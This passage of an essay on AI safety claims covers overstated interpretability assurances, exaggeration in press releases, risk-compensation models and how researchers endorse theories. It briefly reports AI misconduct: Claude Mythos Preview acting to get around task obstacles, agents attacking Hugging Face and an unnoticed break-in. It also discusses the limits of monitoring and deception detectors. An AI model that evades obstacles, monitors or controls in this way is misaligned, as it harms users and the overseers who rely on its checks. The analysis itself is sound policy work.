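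Well-known people signed the letter to Biden. The Press Herald listed the chief executives of the software company Replit, the French AI developer Mistral and the online retail company Shopify among them. The programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, also signed. A politician could reasonably have assumed that LeCun, at least, would have caught a basic error about neural networks.

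Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on this problem, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. He called it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". By June 2024 Carmack had said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue. *If Anyone Builds It* reports no known case of the firm or any signatory contacting either government to correct it.

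Later research did not support the claim either. In January 2025, 14 months after the letter, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out what the field had yet to solve. Its authors included Nanda and researchers from Anthropic and several universities. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps of a model's computation. In April 2025, Amodei still treated the opacity of models as a serious danger.

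Confidence in interpretability probably did not cause the firm's low estimate of AI risk. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and opposed the regulation, and Casado attacks "AI doomerism" at the start of his statement, before mentioning any research. The firm seems to have started from the view that the danger was small and used interpretability to support it. The claim was more likely to have lowered overall risk estimates among the people who received it. A senator with no settled view who is told that researchers can now explain what AI models do has a reason to worry less about deception, accidents and many other risks. It is unknown whether any official's estimate fell.

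### Did the researchers contribute?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT who also co-wrote *Open Problems*, thought that interpretability researchers shared some of the blame. In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, Casper (2024) argued that the way Anthropic presented its interpretability work had real consequences and "seems to have led to" the black-box claim. He complained about hand-picked examples, sweeping summary sentences and a burst of promotion by the company and its staff with each new paper. He was beginning to wonder whether "safety washing" (research that mainly makes a company look safe) explained the work better than practical safety did.

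Before Anthropic published its May 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders, Casper listed ten things it might achieve and gave each a probability. The probabilities added up to 3.74 and the paper achieved three, so it fell short of his expectations by less than one achievement, which is weak evidence of overselling. His stronger criticism was that Anthropic had not shown that the technique could compete with other ways of finding or removing a harmful behaviour. Ten months later, the DeepMind team's disappointing comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes supported this criticism.

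One reader agreed with most of the post but thought this accusation unfair. Anthropic's researchers had said plainly that much remained to be done, and their paper admitted it was unclear whether their measures captured what they fundamentally cared about. The reader blamed the firm, and a second reader went further, saying that it was lying to governments and had not been misled by anyone's hype.

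Casper agreed that these points were basically fair, but wanted to know where the misconception came from. He suspected that sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to it. He suggested that researchers write defensively, so that their sentences are harder to misuse for people with an interest in doing so.

The dates weaken both sides' arguments, because Andreessen Horowitz sent its letter six months before any of the quoted text was published. That sentence comes from the May 2024 paper, and the caveats that the first reader quoted in Anthropic's defence come from the same paper and a New York Times article published that day. If an Anthropic result did inspire the claim, it was most likely one from October 2023, in which the company's researchers used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in a very small model with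 a single layer. Anyone who read how small the model was would have known that the result was weak evidence about the models people use.

Since the firm never named its "recent advancements", nobody outside can trace the sentence to a particular paper, and there is no public evidence of what its writer believed. Carmack's explanation suggests carelessness, at least among the signatories, and a careless writer could have got the idea from an enthusiastic headline. Even if that happened, the firm was responsible for checking the claim before giving it to a president. Casper's advice is worth following whoever was to blame, because it takes researchers little effort.

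### How exaggeration gets into the news

Health research offers better evidence of where exaggeration enters. In 2014 a team led by Petroc Sumner, a psychologist at Cardiff University, reported in the BMJ on 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011. The team compared the releases with the papers they described and with the 668 news stories that followed. It counted a statement as exaggerated if it was stronger than the corresponding statement in the paper.

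| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories that contained it after an exaggerated release | News stories that contained it after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Saying that one thing causes another | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but it was usually already in the press release. Assuming every release led to the same number of stories, about 70% of stories with exaggerated advice or causal claims followed a release with the same problem, as did 83% of stories that exaggerated what animal results meant for people. Universities normally ask the scientists to approve a release, so the scientists had a chance to object.

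Sumner's study was observational, and some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. The team also measured exaggeration against each paper, so it did not count any exaggeration in the paper itself. It found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, which is encouraging for cautious scientists.

The closest parallel in AI to assuming that a mouse study's result holds in humans is assuming that a small model's result holds in a large one. The problem is probably worse at AI companies than at universities, because a company can write a paper, publish it on its own website without independent peer review, and announce it the same day, as Casper complained that Anthropic does. Journalists then have no outside referee's opinion to compare with the announcement.

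### Who is most certain?

In the black-box case, investors left out the caveats that researchers had written. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed a similar pattern among people who worked on nuclear missiles. In his 1990 book Inventing Accuracy, a history of missile guidance, he sketched a curve showing how people's uncertainty about a technology varies with their distance from the research.

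The engineers who built and tested the missile guidance systems knew how many assumptions the accuracy figures depended on, and had moderate doubts. Programme managers and others who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures had very few doubts. Outsiders and supporters of a rival technology, such as bombers, were the most uncertain. Some critics pointed out that nobody had ever fired the missiles over the Arctic, where they would fly in a war. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among committed users the *certainty trough*.

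Ana's deception detector illustrates how the trough could affect a release decision. Ana thinks the detector catches 60% of hidden problems, so a clean result lowers her estimate from 10% to 4.3%. The release manager, who has seen her successful demonstrations but none of the failed runs, assumes it catches 90% and arrives at 1.1%. A critic who assumes 20% arrives at 8.2%. The manager's estimate is about a quarter of Ana's, even though Ana is the detector's proponent.

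The black-box case fits MacKenzie's curve quite well. Researchers said the problem was unsolved, while investors in AI said it was solved. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. They are hardly hostile to the field, though, and say they once advised a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could. The case became known because the investors' claim was so extreme, which means it is not evidence that the pattern is common.

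In 2005 the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged the idea that the people who produce knowledge are the best judges of its accuracy. Lahsen had interviewed and observed climate modellers, who build computer simulations of the atmosphere and oceans, and other atmospheric scientists who worked with them. Modellers were sometimes worse at noticing where a model departed from the real atmosphere than colleagues who worked mainly with observations. The modellers spent most of their working lives on simulations, and one described how easily people start calling the simulated ocean "the ocean".

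Lahsen also found it hard to separate the producers of climate models from the users. Someone who develops the cloud component of a large model relies on ocean components that other people built. She objected to placing people on a single scale of distance from the research, which leaves out their training, their career interests and how often they compare the model with anything outside it. She did not conclude that climate models were useless or that modellers were always overconfident.

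AI safety has examples of both patterns. Nanda's team was wrong about sparse autoencoders, a tool it knew well, and found this out by comparing the tool with something else, as Lahsen might have predicted. The employees who write a developer's risk report depend on detectors and audits that colleagues built, much as MacKenzie's programme managers depended on the engineers' figures. These employees may not know about the failed runs, even if they work in the same building as the researchers.

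A developer could find out which group is most overconfident by asking a detector's builders, the staff who will rely on it and some outside testers to estimate what share of hidden problems it catches. Another team could then plant problems and count how many the detector catches. Until someone does this repeatedly, there is no good reason to assume that either the proponents or the people who rely on them are more cautious.

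### A correction after three days

Anthropic published its report on the risks from Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the introduction, Anthropic said it believed it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and added, "we also believe we have an achievable path to doing so". Three days later, it replaced this broad assurance and made several related changes.

| | 7 April | 10 April |
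|---|---|---|
| Which risks there is a path for | "Risks", with no limit | "At least" the alignment failures identified in Mythos Preview |
| Where the path leads | Keeping risks low | "Significant improvement" |
| When Anthropic sees no fundamental barriers | No limit given | "At current and near-future capability levels" |
| What testers attacked when checking the monitoring of training | The monitoring system | One key component of it |

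The first change matters most. Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview take concerning actions to get around obstacles in its tasks, and thought it knew how to reduce that behaviour. The original sentence applied this confidence to every risk under discussion, including failures no one had seen yet. This is the same kind of mistake as spillover, although hurried drafting could also explain it. The overall risk rating did not change.

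Anthropic explained in a changelog at the front of the new version that it was clarifying which risks it meant. It did not mention there that it had also substantially weakened the promised result. A developer that cuts a risk from 20% to 10% has made a significant improvement, but the risk is still not low.

Near the end of the report, Anthropic originally wrote that keeping alignment risks low would take significant and continuing investment. The revised report covers fewer dangers, and in it Anthropic expects to need that investment "even for just" failures like those it had already identified.

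Even a seemingly technical correction, like the one to the testing claim, can change a risk estimate. Suppose a monitoring system has two stages, and testers find that the first catches 90% of bad behaviour. If the second stage correctly passes on 70% of what it receives, the whole system catches only 63%. Anyone who applied the 90% figure to the whole system would expect it to miss 10% of bad behaviour, when it would miss 37%.

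Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the report within days and for dating the change. The first version also contained a warning that success was "far from guaranteed", but it came more than fifty pages after the assurance, and a journalist or a legislator's assistant might well have read only the introduction.

### Limiting what a claim covers

The changes suggest some rules for anyone writing a safety claim:

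- Name the dangers that the claim covers. The Mythos Preview rating, for instance, excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes by the model, so nobody should quote it as the total risk from the model.
- State the result in terms that a reader cannot mistake for a stronger one. "Lower risk" and "low risk" look almost alike and can differ tenfold in meaning.
- Say when the claim expires. Anthropic warned that its findings might not apply even to a similar later model, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of the last stages of training.
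- Describe the part that was tested, and claim no more for the whole system than that test supports.
- Put the most important limit in the same sentence as the claim, since people quote sentences and leave out the pages around them.

Anthropic's revised report still breaks the first of these rules in one place. The company analysed six routes to harm and acknowledged that nobody deeply understands the full range of such risks. It then claimed that those six, together with similar routes that the same safeguards address, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". It is hard to see how anyone could know that without understanding the full range. Anthropic could more safely have claimed to cover most of the risk from the routes it had identified.

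People can follow these rules without hiding their enthusiasm. In 2024, researchers at Transluce asked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. They found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded, and says he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought so directly. He also said that the same repair would be trivial in a five-line program, and compared the progress to climbing one foot of a thousand-foot ascent.

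Under these rules, the claim in the letter to Biden would read something like, "Researchers have recently found recognisable patterns inside a very small language model, but nobody can yet explain the reasoning of the models people use." That sentence would have been accurate in November 2023, but useless to the firm because it supports the opposite conclusion. An argument needs better evidence if a claim no longer supports it once the claim's limits are stated.

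### California's law on false statements

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has prohibited some false assurances about AI. It applies to *frontier developers*, those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own published safety framework.

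The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers certain incidents, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the large developers.

The prohibition has an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that honestly believed a false assurance therefore qualifies only if the assurance was also reasonable.

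Even if the law had existed in 2023, it would not have applied to the letter to Biden, because Andreessen Horowitz was an investor and not a frontier developer. If a developer had called its own models safe from catastrophe on the grounds that researchers had solved the black-box problem, sincerely believing this would probably not have protected it. The belief was unreasonable if Nanda is right that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the problem was unsolved.

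A prosecutor would find it much harder to build a case on Anthropic's sentence about an achievable path, because it was a forecast that Anthropic presented as a belief and narrowed within three days. The "very low" misalignment rating of June 2026 would also be difficult to challenge, because the staff who gave it apparently did not know about the break-ins. But METR had already questioned the tests, and Anthropic probably held records of the incidents, so a court would have to decide how hard a reasonable developer should have looked.

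The US Supreme Court considered a similar question about honest opinions in a 2015 securities case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare. It held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By analogy, a developer might mislead people by calling a risk very low without mentioning that it skipped a test they would expect it to have run. A California court interpreting SB 53 might find this reasoning useful but would not have to follow it.

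The law is therefore likely to catch a developer that is much more confident than its evidence or its peers' judgment would support, but it is poorly suited to errors that a whole field shares. In the earlier example of a thousand researchers, each method's proponents overrated it on average, although none was careless or dishonest. A developer that relied on their consensus would have a strong argument that it had acted reasonably, even though the public had received an assurance based on an inflated estimate.

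## Whether safety progress brings deployment forward

Exaggerated assurances of safety can lead people to accept dangers they would otherwise have refused, but accurate assurances can also change what people do. A developer that learns its model is safer than it thought may release it sooner or start work on a stronger one, which offsets some of the safety gain. Taking more risk because protection has improved, or because people believe it has, is called *risk compensation*. Nobody has measured how much this happens in AI, so most of the debate relies on informal argument and simple models.

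### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) divides AI safety problems by whether the people who decide on deployment can see them. Company leaders and policymakers can understand a *legible* problem, so they are unlikely to allow deployment while it looks unsolved. They may well allow deployment with an *illegible* problem unsolved, because it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

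A model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon on request is a legible problem. Dai was reluctant to name illegible problems in the post because most readers would dismiss them as unreal. Elsewhere, Dai has listed the possibility that AI will give some people enormous power that corrupts their values.

If leaders wait only for the legible problems, solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Suppose researchers will solve the last legible problem in 2032 and an important illegible one in 2034. Leaders will then deploy two years too early. If extra funding solves the legible problem in 2030, they will deploy four years too early. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, much like work that makes AI more capable. Dai considers getting leaders to see an illegible problem almost as good as solving it, because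 they will then wait for a solution.

In this argument, the leaders may be right that they have solved the problem they were waiting for, but they mistakenly assume that no others remain. The argument works even if nobody is overconfident about a method.

### Do leaders wait?

One reader distrusted arguments against making a plain improvement on the grounds that other people will react badly to it. The standard reply to such arguments is that "good things are good". A more careful reply is to fix the legible problem anyway and fight the bad reaction directly, for example by campaigning for stricter rules on deployment. Dai answered that people who build more capable AI could say the same, because their work also does most of its harm only if somebody deploys it too early. Whether to make the improvement therefore depends on how likely and how large the bad reaction is.

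Other readers doubted that leaders delay deployment over safety problems at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If leaders would not wait for legible problems to be solved, solving those problems does not bring deployment forward.

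Another reader applied this to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic, which had prompted the post. The reader thought the company was unlikely to delay a model just because the document describing how it should behave was mediocre. Without Carlsmith's work on that document, it would release an equally dangerous model on the same date with worse instructions.

Dai replied that the argument still works if one replaces "legible" with "actually likely to hold up deployment". That version is much narrower, because it requires showing that a particular problem is holding up a particular release. At least one problem probably did hold up a release in 2026, since the classifiers on Fable 5 seem to have made its general release possible. Those classifiers do little about a model that acts recklessly on its own.

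### Easy problems as practice for hard ones

Paul Christiano had answered a similar objection almost three years earlier. Between 2017 and 2020 he worked at OpenAI on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Critics said this made models more profitable and better behaved on the surface, but left the deeper danger that a model would learn to mislead its raters.

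*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) argues that researchers can rarely make progress on the harder problems until they have put the basic solutions into practice. Debate between models, for instance, needs much of the same machinery as RLHF, so a team that has built RLHF has already learned how to build much of what debate requires. A working system also gives researchers real failures to study, when before they had only arguments about what might go wrong.

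He did not think that RLHF had created a false sense of security that kept companies from fixing deeper problems. Without RLHF, he argued, companies would have covered up the same surface faults with cruder tricks.

In the post, Dai anticipates the point about practice and asks whether Christiano should look for problems even less legible than the ones RLHF was preparing for. Christiano raised another difficulty in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had expected debate and related techniques to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Much of the practice therefore came years before anyone could use it, and researchers could perhaps have waited until other people developed RLHF anyway.

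The same comments include rare estimates of how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI development. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and its release had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano guessed that without the release, human-level AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. A critic, who also blamed RLHF for much of ChatGPT's success, guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses cover the effect of the money and competition that a popular product attracts, but not Dai's mechanism, in which leaders go ahead because they feel reassured.

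### A developer with a fixed tolerance

A toy model can separate real progress from overrated progress. In the model, a developer keeps raising its system's capability until it perceives a 1% risk of catastrophe, and then releases the system. The risk, in per cent, is capability divided by safety. Safety starts at 10 in arbitrary units, so the developer stops at a capability of 10.

Researchers then double safety to 20. At the old capability the risk would be 0.5%, but the developer tolerates 1%, so it increases capability to 20. The public gets a more capable system at the same risk as before, even though the safety progress was real and the developer judged it correctly.

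Now let the developer overrate the same method and believe that safety has risen to 60. It stops at a capability of 60, where it perceives a risk of 1%. Since safety is really 20, the actual risk is 3%. More generally:

actual risk = tolerated risk × the factor by which the developer underrates risk

Real progress does not appear in this formula. If the method had achieved nothing and the developer believed that it had tripled safety, the actual risk would also be 3%. Under the formula, better methods lead only to more capability, and lowering the risk requires correcting the developer's estimate. An experiment that exposes a falsely reassuring test, like the one Anthropic's interpretability team ran on Sonnet 4.5, would therefore reduce risk more than repairing a fault that everyone already knew about.

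Dai's argument also depends on a hidden problem that the developer does not count. Suppose this problem adds a risk equal to capability divided by 20.

| What researchers do | Capability at release | Risk the developer counts | Hidden risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Halve the visible risk at every level of capability | 20 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Solve the hidden problem | 10 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
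| Reveal the hidden problem without solving it | 6.7 | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Work on the visible problem raises the total risk, as Dai feared. Revealing the hidden problem lowers the total risk as much as solving it would, but the developer has to accept a weaker system.

### What the tolerance model leaves out

In the model, the developer can raise capability instantly and without limit. If nobody can yet build a system with a capability above 12, doubling safety cuts the risk to 0.6%, because the developer cannot trade the rest of the safety gain for more capability. Even without that limit, a stronger system takes months or years to build, and in the meantime the public has the old capability at half the risk.

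No developer is known to follow a fixed rule like this either, and Anthropic's ratings in 2026 did not track its releases closely. A developer's tolerance presumably depends on what it stands to gain. The economist Philip Trammell builds this into a model of a single developer in *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024). With capability C and safety S, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If the developer avoids it, the outcome is worth C + k, where k is how much better life without the AI is than the catastrophe. The developer chooses C to make the product of the two as large as possible, which gives:

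C = S − k if S is greater than k; otherwise it does not deploy

When k = 10, the developer builds nothing if safety is 10 or below, so the risk is zero. At a safety of 20, the developer chooses a capability of 10, and the chance of catastrophe is 39%. At a safety of 100, the chance is 59%. These percentages come from a deliberately simple formula and are not forecasts, but they show how better safety can create a danger by making deployment worthwhile.

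Trammell compares this with flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would board one and there would be fewer crashes. But after flying became common, further safety work made each flight much safer, since passengers gain very little from a recklessly flown plane. He expects that wherever extra capability eventually stops being worth much, risk will rise at first as safety improves and then fall.

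Perceived risk also depends on what has recently gone wrong. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), a post written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, compares safety effort to a thermostat. Visible failures frighten companies and governments into doing more safety work, which makes failures rarer, and then the effort drops again. On this view, a researcher who prevents small failures may only be replacing work that those failures would have prompted.

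The post tentatively suggests that companies should hold off on using some of their controls on AI systems, so that warning signs appear while the systems are still too weak to take over. That seems a poor gamble, because someone would have to know when the systems are no longer too weak, and a failure can't serve as a warning while it goes unnoticed, like the break-in that Anthropic missed for about seven months.

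### Developers with rivals

The best-known model of this problem with competition is a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model in plain terms and introduces an interactive version.

In the model, companies compete to build a new technology, and each faces a trade-off between safety and performance. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, and so a larger reward if it avoids disaster. A safety breakthrough lets companies reach any given level of performance more safely. There may also be a *performance boundary*, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive.

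Companies in this model have no fixed tolerance for risk, since each weighs the chance of disaster against the chance of beating its rivals. The results can still closely resemble those of the tolerance model. Companies operating well short of the boundary may use all of a safety breakthrough to increase performance, leaving the risk unchanged, but those at the boundary cannot do this, so any safety improvement lowers the risk.

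Safety research therefore helps most when companies are reckless, because reckless companies are already at the boundary. When companies are somewhat careful, a small improvement may not help at all, and only one large enough to bring them to the boundary is sure to help. A technique that makes modest systems safer, but not the most powerful ones, can also reduce risk because it gives companies less reason to move to more powerful systems.

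In the Trager model, better safety raises total risk only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. However, the model leaves out the possibility that safety research pushes the boundary itself outwards, which critics say RLHF did.

Three of the same researchers found the bad outcome less unusual when they modelled rival states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, each state can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A safety improvement can raise the risk by making a state willing to deploy a dangerous version it would otherwise have held back. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk. That level is lower for bitter enemies, because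 they need less encouragement to deploy the dangerous version.

Differences in risk tolerance can have a similar effect. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers actors who will accept more risk than is good for humanity. Suppose a careful developer accepts a risk of up to 1%, a selfish one accepts up to 5%, and the best available system carries a risk of 8%, so neither deploys it. If someone publishes a technique that cuts the system's risk to 4%, the selfish developer deploys it, and the world's risk rises from zero to 4%. A technique that cut the system's risk to 0.5% would have raised the world's risk far less.

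Safety progress can also reduce how much firms give up by holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady speed. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits. Firms that keep pace with safety run no risk but give up some growth.

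Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, safety research moves at half of racing speed, and racing carries the same risk of disaster every year. The firms then do better by both keeping to the pace of safety research whenever that risk is above 5% a year. If safety research speeds up to 80% of racing speed, they do better by keeping to its pace whenever the risk is above 2% a year, because they give up less profit growth by waiting.

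So faster safety research brings capability forward in this model too, but it can replace a dangerous race with safe progress. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low enough, each firm may still race because it expects the other to, even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. The firms in the model also know exactly how far safety research has progressed. If an overrated method led both to overestimate that progress, they would advance capability too far and run the risk they meant to avoid.

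Real people may pay less attention to the size of the risk than any of these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether participants in a simplified race responded mainly to the risk, to their own taste for risk or to their position, and found that falling behind drove unsafe development. A developer that behaved this way might not speed up on learning that its system was safer, but would take risks when a rival pulled ahead.

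### Cyclists and racing drivers

Researchers outside AI have looked for risk compensation for decades. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no such effect.

Bicycle helmets are a particularly well-studied case. Opponents of helmets have long argued that they make cyclists feel safe and therefore ride less carefully. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviews 23 studies of whether helmet wearers take more risks. Eighteen gave the idea no support, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely.

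Cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets, which could hide a small effect in studies that only compare wearers with non-wearers. But the review makes it hard to believe that cyclists routinely cancel out the whole benefit.

The evidence for a large effect is strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Trammell suggests the size of the effect depends on how much people gain from taking more risk. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is noticeably more likely to win, whereas an ordinary cyclist mostly arrives a little earlier. He thinks compensation probably offsets only some of the safety gain in most fields, partly because people take time to notice that they are safer and adjust.

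When developers only partly compensate for real safety progress, some of its benefit remains. In the tolerance model, a developer that used only half of the room it was allowed would go from a capability of 10 to 15 after safety doubled, and the risk would fall from 1% to 0.75%. If it overrated the method threefold, however, using half of the room it thought it had would take it to 35, and the actual risk would rise to 1.75%. Evidence that people compensate only partly is therefore much less reassuring when they have also misjudged the protection.

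Like racing drivers, AI companies have rivals to beat, but risk compensation also requires that fear of an accident is holding them back. In 2024, one reader of *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI companies were holding back for this reason. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but he expected more as systems became more dangerous. The limits on Anthropic's Mythos models and the slower release of OpenAI's Astra in 2026 suggest that both companies now show some restraint, which they could relax if a method reassured them.

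The same reader thought that much safety research would do good even then, because it helps developers agree on how large the risk is. If they disagree, the developer that expects the least danger is likely to deploy first, and the lowest of several estimates is usually too low, for the same reason that a researcher's favourite method is usually overrated.

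## Keeping optimism and risk estimates apart in one person's mind

An overrated method would do much less harm if its proponents could work on it wholeheartedly and still judge the danger as soberly as someone with no stake in the method. Philosophers have good arguments that it is reasonable to do both, but the experiments that come closest to testing whether people can do so have had discouraging results.

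### Working on an idea without believing it

In 1977 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. He thought scientists could reasonably pursue a young theory that was solving problems quickly, even if an older rival had solved many more. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, points out that saying a scientist "chose" a theory can hide this difference, because it leaves open whether the scientist believes it. Ana, who gives her deception detector a one in five chance of working, is pursuing it without accepting that it will work.

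But she can hardly keep stopping to remind herself that it will probably fail. She might instead do what the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called accepting a claim, as distinct from believing it. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, which people cannot switch on at will. Acceptance is a policy of using a claim as a premise, which people can adopt deliberately. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent, and build the case on that, without believing it.

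Michael Bratman added that people accept things in one setting and not in another. In one of his examples, someone planning a building project assumes that every cost will reach the top of its estimated range, because running out of money would be very bad. The same person would use a lower figure when betting on the final cost. Ana could likewise assume in the laboratory that the detector will work, and in a release meeting that it catches no more than it has in tests set by other people. Neither assumption has to match her beliefs.

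In *Rational Endorsement*, Will Fleisher develops the idea for research. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and Ellie agrees that this is more likely. But hardly anyone is working on a rival explanation, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, so she takes it up. She defends it in print, plans her experiments around it, and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

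Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude *endorsement*. A person who endorses a theory speaks up for it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, and sticks with it despite serious counter-evidence, all to help the field as a whole. A person can sensibly endorse a theory they think is probably false, as long as they don't know it is false, but it would be irrational for them to believe it.

A field benefits from such people. Fleisher describes a dispute over small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores, which some scientists assigned to a new species and others identified as modern humans with a growth disorder. The dispute led both sides to look for new evidence and re-examine old assumptions.

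The reasons for endorsing a theory also have to meet the field's standards. For example, Fleisher doesn't count a laboratory being near a good sandwich shop as a reason to endorse its project's theory, even if better lunches would lead to better research. By that standard, an employer's hope of releasing a model sooner is not a reason to endorse a safety method.

Endorsement applies only within a domain of research. That restriction would protect a risk estimate, but it is harder to apply in AI safety than in entomology. Fleisher's domains are ordinary fields and subfields, but building a deception detector and judging whether a new model is deceptive belong to the same subfield, and the same people may discuss both in one meeting. Those researchers have to limit endorsement to particular questions instead. Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* suggests this approach by linking what researchers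 may assert to the question under discussion. It may be fair for Ana to say "The detector works" when colleagues are deciding what to build next, but quite wrong when they are deciding whether to release a model.

### When the public overhears

Ellie's colleagues know how to interpret her claims. Dang and Bright (2021) defend claims like hers in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*. Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912, Bragg argued in papers and letters to *Nature* that X-rays and gamma rays consisted mainly of particles, each made of a positive and a negative charge bound together. He knew that most physicists disagreed and that the evidence as a whole favored their view. In 1910 he privately told a German colleague that the theory seemed the best model available, adding, "I have no right to claim more".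 Two years later, an experiment that diffracted X-rays through crystals ruled out the theory.

Bragg's advocacy was still useful. He worked with high-energy X-rays, which behaved more like particles, while his chief critic, Charles Barkla, worked with lower-energy ones, which behaved more like waves. Because both men published, physicists eventually learned that the energy of X-rays depends on how they are produced.

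Dang and Bright suggest a standard for such claims. An author may publish a claim if someone would be justified in believing it knowing only the results of the latest study, properly carried out, and the earlier papers that the field expects its authors to have read. The standard deliberately sets aside other things the author may know, such as how often promising results in the field turn out to be wrong. Someone deciding on a release needs that information. Ana could write a proper paper concluding that her detector finds deception, but it would be a mistake to use that conclusion as a safety claim.

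Dang and Bright do not extend this permission to statements made for the public or policymakers, and they warn that confusing the two kinds of statement can be disastrous. Their example of the stricter kind is the climate assessment that the IPCC writes mainly for governments.

AI companies make the two kinds of statement hard to separate. A system card, for example, addresses customers, legislators and other researchers at once, and a reader cannot tell from a sentence which standard its writer had in mind. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher argues that such assertions are not insincere because they do not deceive anyone. That seems right among researchers who share the convention, but a senator who has never heard of it may well be deceived. The stricter standard should therefore apply to every sentence in a document with a mixed readership.

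### Sealing off a useful falsehood

Endorsement requires Ana to work as hard for a one in five chance of success as other people would for a near certainty. Some people find it easier to let themselves believe they will succeed. In his January 2014 post *Dark Arts of Rationality*, Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, recommended doing this on purpose.

Soares found that certain beliefs he knew to be wrong made him more productive, so he kept them in mental compartments. In one compartment, he was certain he could understand any idea a human had ever had, though outside it he thought this only moderately probable.

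He went further with AI, convincing his intuitions that there was a "hard 15 year timer" until a disastrous AI arrived, although his considered view was that it might take decades and was one danger among several. He did this to help himself specialise. He reasoned that if a problem deserves 30% of the world's research effort, it is more efficient for 30% of researchers to work on it full time than for everyone to give it 30% of their day. But he found it hard to devote himself to something that his intuitions rated at only 30%.

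He advised readers to check their sealed-off beliefs regularly against their real ones. He also warned that a belief planted in one's intuitions becomes the default whenever one isn't paying attention, and he did not generally recommend that technique to others. A note at the top of the post now disclaims the whole argument and states that people can get all the same benefits without compromising how they form beliefs.

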